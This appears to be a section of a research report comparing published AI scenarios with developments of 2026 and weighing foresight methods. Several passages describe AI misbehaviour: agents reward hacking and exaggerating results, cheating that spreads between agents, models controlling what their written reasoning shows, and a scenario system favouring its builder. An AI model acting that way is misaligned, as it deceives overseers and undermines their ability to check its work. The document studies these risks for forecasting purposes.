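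### Attacks with cheap agents

The clearest match is the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in autumn 2026. In "Take-off", one of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, open-weight models cause a notable rise in cyber misuse during 2027, and most organisations adapt by adopting AI defence tools. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the attacking agents at the end of 2027 have only shallow insights, but small companies and local governments cannot cope with the number of them.

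The real attacks were closer to the milder version and came several months early. The agency thought good security practice could mostly prevent them. The British scenarios had also included the danger. In GO-Science's "AI 'Wild West'" scenario, many actors run moderately capable systems, and tools made for malicious use become more common.

Neither GO-Science nor Kokotajlo and colleagues would have needed an elaborate search to find a future with a wave of ordinary cybercrime. GO-Science had already listed cyberattacks among the risks people could see in 2023. *AI 2027* shows that a detailed scenario can still omit a well-known danger. Its account of 2026 concentrates on Chinese plans to steal an American model and on the Pentagon's interest in cyber tools, and does not include such a crime wave.

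### Reasoning that people cannot read

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a way to check them. In *AI 2027*, a company adds a faster internal thought process to its model in March 2027. By September, not even the previous model can follow the newest one's reasoning. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar change in "Unstable Pause", an ending that begins in 2029. The change makes inspection methods that depend on reading text ineffective.

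The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning and had become better at controlling what their written reasoning showed when asked to. Both scenario teams had therefore anticipated the problem, and neither team's date has arrived yet.

The cause is different, though. In both stories, readable reasoning largely disappears because developers adopt a new design. The institute described models that can still write their reasoning out but need to do so less and less. A regulator that had prepared by watching for the new design might have had no warning.

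A story needs only one cause for each event, so the writers may have considered the gradual version and dropped it, which would make it a discarded candidate. A premortem on the loss of readable reasoning could have recovered it, but only if a participant knew how much a model can do without writing anything down.

### Open models behind a closed frontier

GO-Science partly anticipated DeepSeek's release in its British scenarios. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release highly capable open-source models, and in "AI 'Wild West'", authoritarian states are among the owners of AI systems. GO-Science still expected a few large technology companies to dominate for the next few years, but thought smaller companies and open-source developers could disrupt the market if computing power, data and funding became less of a barrier. DeepSeek's cheaply trained Chinese model was an example of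 such disruption.

When GO-Science published an updated set of scenarios in June 2026, it described China as the leader in open-weight systems. It also expected a few companies to keep controlling the most advanced models while slightly weaker ones became widely available.

The 2023 scenarios had no clear place for that mixture because they lacked a separate parameter for each part of it. GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 for access, and the five scores were 5, 1, 5, 1 and 1. This single score combined who controls the best systems with how easily everyone else can get a good one. In reality, very few actors controlled the best systems, but everyone else could get a good one quite easily.

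Morphological analysis, which GO-Science was already using, could have produced the mixture if the team had treated control of the frontier and the availability of models as separate questions. In 2026, GO-Science made a similar split elsewhere, separating job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. Its access parameter still covers both frontier control and model availability.

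The update also seems to have dropped a future in which anyone can download the most capable models, even though that future became easier to imagine after DeepSeek. In the 2023 set, only "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had the top score for both capability and access. GO-Science merged it into "Take-Off", whose main predecessor scored 1 for access, and the published list of changes does not include a higher score. The new scenario about open models, "Open Frontier", assumes that progress slows, so it does not appear to cover that future either.

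### Mathematics ahead of other abilities

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was one of many AI results in mathematics that year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. All of these results came after the cutoffs of the four documents.

The earlier scenarios do include mathematics. In "The Plateau", Özcan and colleagues expected models to do especially well in coding and mathematics by early 2026, because answers there are clearly right or wrong. In "Take-off", a company's AI wins over a sceptical mathematician in 2028 with a proof built around that person's favourite technique. In one ending, set in the early 2030s, some AI systems are so driven to solve mathematical problems that they compete with people for resources. But none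 of the five scenarios describes AI settling a series of famous problems while it is still unreliable at other work.

In *AI 2027*, mathematics is mainly something the models train on. The numerical forecasts for early 2026 cover basic computer tasks, hacking and AI research engineering. This focus suits a story about AI that speeds up its own development, but it gives readers little reason to think about the effects of mathematical discoveries.

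The Centre for Future Generations' table was missing a parameter, since none of its nine parameters records which field AI masters first. Forecasters at most underweighted the outcome, since both Metaculus and LEAP had asked about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems.

A scenario team could have found the missing parameter by comparing its list with the questions on forecasting sites. It would then have had to treat progress in mathematics separately from general AI progress, and to believe that a run of solved problems would matter to non-mathematicians. By June 2026, GO-Science had allowed for AI progressing unevenly across fields. In its middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 and outperforms them in certain fields.

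### A government that punishes its own developer

On 25 September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The government refused any restrictions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

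Two of the documents describe how an AI company's interests may conflict with a government's. In *AI 2027*, the White House worries in October 2027 that the leading company's aims may diverge from those of the United States. It considers replacing the chief executive, then settles for a joint oversight committee. In "Diplomacy", Özcan and colleagues describe a trial, set before the end of 2026, of an AI system for military logistics and targeting. An audit during the trial finds that the system keeps recommending strategies that favour the company that built it.

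In the stories, however, as the government becomes more worried, it draws the companies closer through contracts, security clearances and seats on company boards. The Centre for Future Generations listed deeper partnerships between AI companies and defence establishments among the trends it saw in 2025, so it had good reason to continue that trend in its stories. The closest the stories come to a conflict between a company and its own government is in "Take-off", where a cautious developer called EthosAI asks for a slowdown and gets no response. In the real dispute, a company refused certain uses of its product, and its government penalised it during a race with China.

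Relations between a government and its own developers are another parameter missing from the centre's nine, which do include rivalry between governments. Adding it might not have been enough. A group judging pairs of values could easily have decided that a country in a race would never cut off one of its best companies, and excluded that combination. Cross-impact balance would have been safer, because a judge could have scored the race as a strong hindrance to such a conflict without ruling it out.

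Role-play would also have had a fair chance of finding the dispute if one team had played a company with written limits on how customers may use its model and another a defence ministry that accepted no limits. RAND's format, in which every player advises the president, would have been less useful.

The event's absence from *AI 2027* is harder to explain. Its writers started from scratch each time instead of working from a published table. Their scrapped drafts might show that they had considered such a dispute, but without those drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the writers rejected the idea or never thought of it.

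### A request to stop studying codes

In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

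In two scenarios, a company holds back a model around the start of 2027 with officials' knowledge. In "Diplomacy", a government testing centre receives a company's new model around New Year 2027, finds that it could speed up work on dangerous pathogens, and persuades the company to delay its release. In *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps a model to itself in January 2027 and tells only a few dozen officials what it can do.

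In both stories, the thing to protect is a model. The companies in the real case had found mathematical weaknesses, which other people can discover independently even if a model is locked up. A plan made for either story would therefore have covered only part of the problem. This miss follows from the previous one about mathematics, because a team with no parameter for mathematical discovery had no reason to ask what depends on it.

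Swanson's method of connecting separate literatures might have led a researcher to ask what a company should do with a result that weakens a widely used code. Work on AI linked language models to mathematical proof, and work on cryptography linked the security of codes to mathematical problems that are assumed to be hard. The researcher would still have had to pick this connection out of thousands.

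### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI models sometimes earn a good score by tricking the program that grades them, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, 94 per cent of the agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

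Reward hacking itself is one of the best-covered subjects in the documents. Özcan and colleagues include it in "The Plateau", "Diplomacy" and "Take-off". In "Take-off", agents exaggerate their results, the AI systems that grade them reward the exaggeration, and the next models learn from it. In *AI 2027*, one model uses statistical tricks to make dull experiments look exciting.

In these stories, bad habits come from training, so every copy of a model has them. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat one model's 300,000 copies as a single actor, arguing that they have far fewer factions than a human organisation. But Vaid's agents behaved differently depending on what their neighbours did. The stories therefore lack a parameter for whether an agent's conduct depends on the agents around it. This matters when a company decides how to test its systems, because an agent that behaves well alone may not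 do so in a team.

Few documents in the March 2026 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository mentioned risks from many AI systems interacting, which hinted at this gap eight months before the experiments. To identify the scenario from that low count, a researcher would have had to interpret it as a sign of neglect rather than unimportance, and then consider that cheating could spread between systems. The experiments show that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in companies' own teams of agents.

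### The bias in choosing these events

A list of seven developments picked with hindsight in December 2026 favors surprising ones, which scenario writers are most likely to have missed, so it makes their record look worse than it was. A list of ordinary trends would make it look better. For example, GO-Science reports that the length of software task that AI could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. *AI 2027* describes rapid gains from AI that writes code over the same period.

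Hindsight can also make scenarios look more accurate than they were. "Take-off" seems to describe the attacks of autumn 2026 partly because a reader who knows about them can skip the paragraphs that do not fit. A larger set of scenarios is also more likely to contain a match. If each story has a 20 per cent chance of containing something like a given news item, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five unrelated stories does. The Centre for Future Generations wrote ten endings, so a match in its set is weaker evidence of foresight than a match in *AI 2027*.

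A proper score would also count the events each document described that did not occur. "The Plateau" has progress levelling off by late 2026, when AI was in fact proving the Riemann hypothesis. Any count of hits and misses has to include this, though it doesn't reflect badly on the team, which also wrote scenarios of rapid progress. The documents have also had different amounts of time to be proved wrong, about three years for the British set and ten months for the OECD's.

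The remedies suggested above have the same weakness. Now that the Anthropic dispute has happened, it is easy to design a role-play game that would produce it. But the same game might have produced thirty other conflicts, and nobody in 2025 would have known which one to prepare for.

### The methods side by side

The records below come from very different tests, so the table does not rank the methods. Costs are examples from individual projects.

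| Method | What it searches | Best documented success in another field | Best AI result | Typical blind spot | Cost in people and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | All combinations of listed values | Alternatives to endless growth in the search for extraterrestrial life | Ten endings from 512 combinations, with a close match to the attacks of 2026 | Parameters nobody listed, and pairs ruled out too quickly | A small group; about 500 judgements for 50,000 combinations |
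| Cross-impact balance | Combinations whose parts support one another | Audit showing too few carbon-intensive climate futures | No strong example | Temporary states and mixed futures | 19 experts for 1,404 scores; days with a language model as judge |
| Red teams, premortems and role-play | Ways a plan can fail, or moves by rivals | Role-players predicted 62 per cent of decisions, against 31 per cent for unaided judgement | Agreements between rivals in *Intelligence Rising* | Slow change, and parties with no player | Premortem: four to six people for 45 minutes. AI crisis game: about 13 people for two hours |
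| Simulation and planning search | Outcomes a model's rules allow | Conditions under which the Colorado River plan fails | No strong example | Anything left out of the model | Specialists to build the model; single runs can take under a second |
| Language models | Patterns in existing text | Faster first drafts of consistency judgements | No strong example | Ideas few people have written about | Little time to generate; people to check and sort |
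| Superforecasters | Probabilities for questions somebody has written | Lasting accuracy on political questions, mostly within a year | Questions from conditional trees, about nine times as informative as popular ones | Unasked questions and sudden gains in ability | 24 interviews for the trees; about 400 panelists a month for LEAP |
| Gap maps and horizon scans | Subjects and links missing from published work | Swanson's fish-oil prediction, which a small trial partly supported | Few documents on interacting AI systems, found before the cheating experiments | Unpublished work and other languages | 7,945 records screened for the MIT repository; 26 people for one horizon scan |
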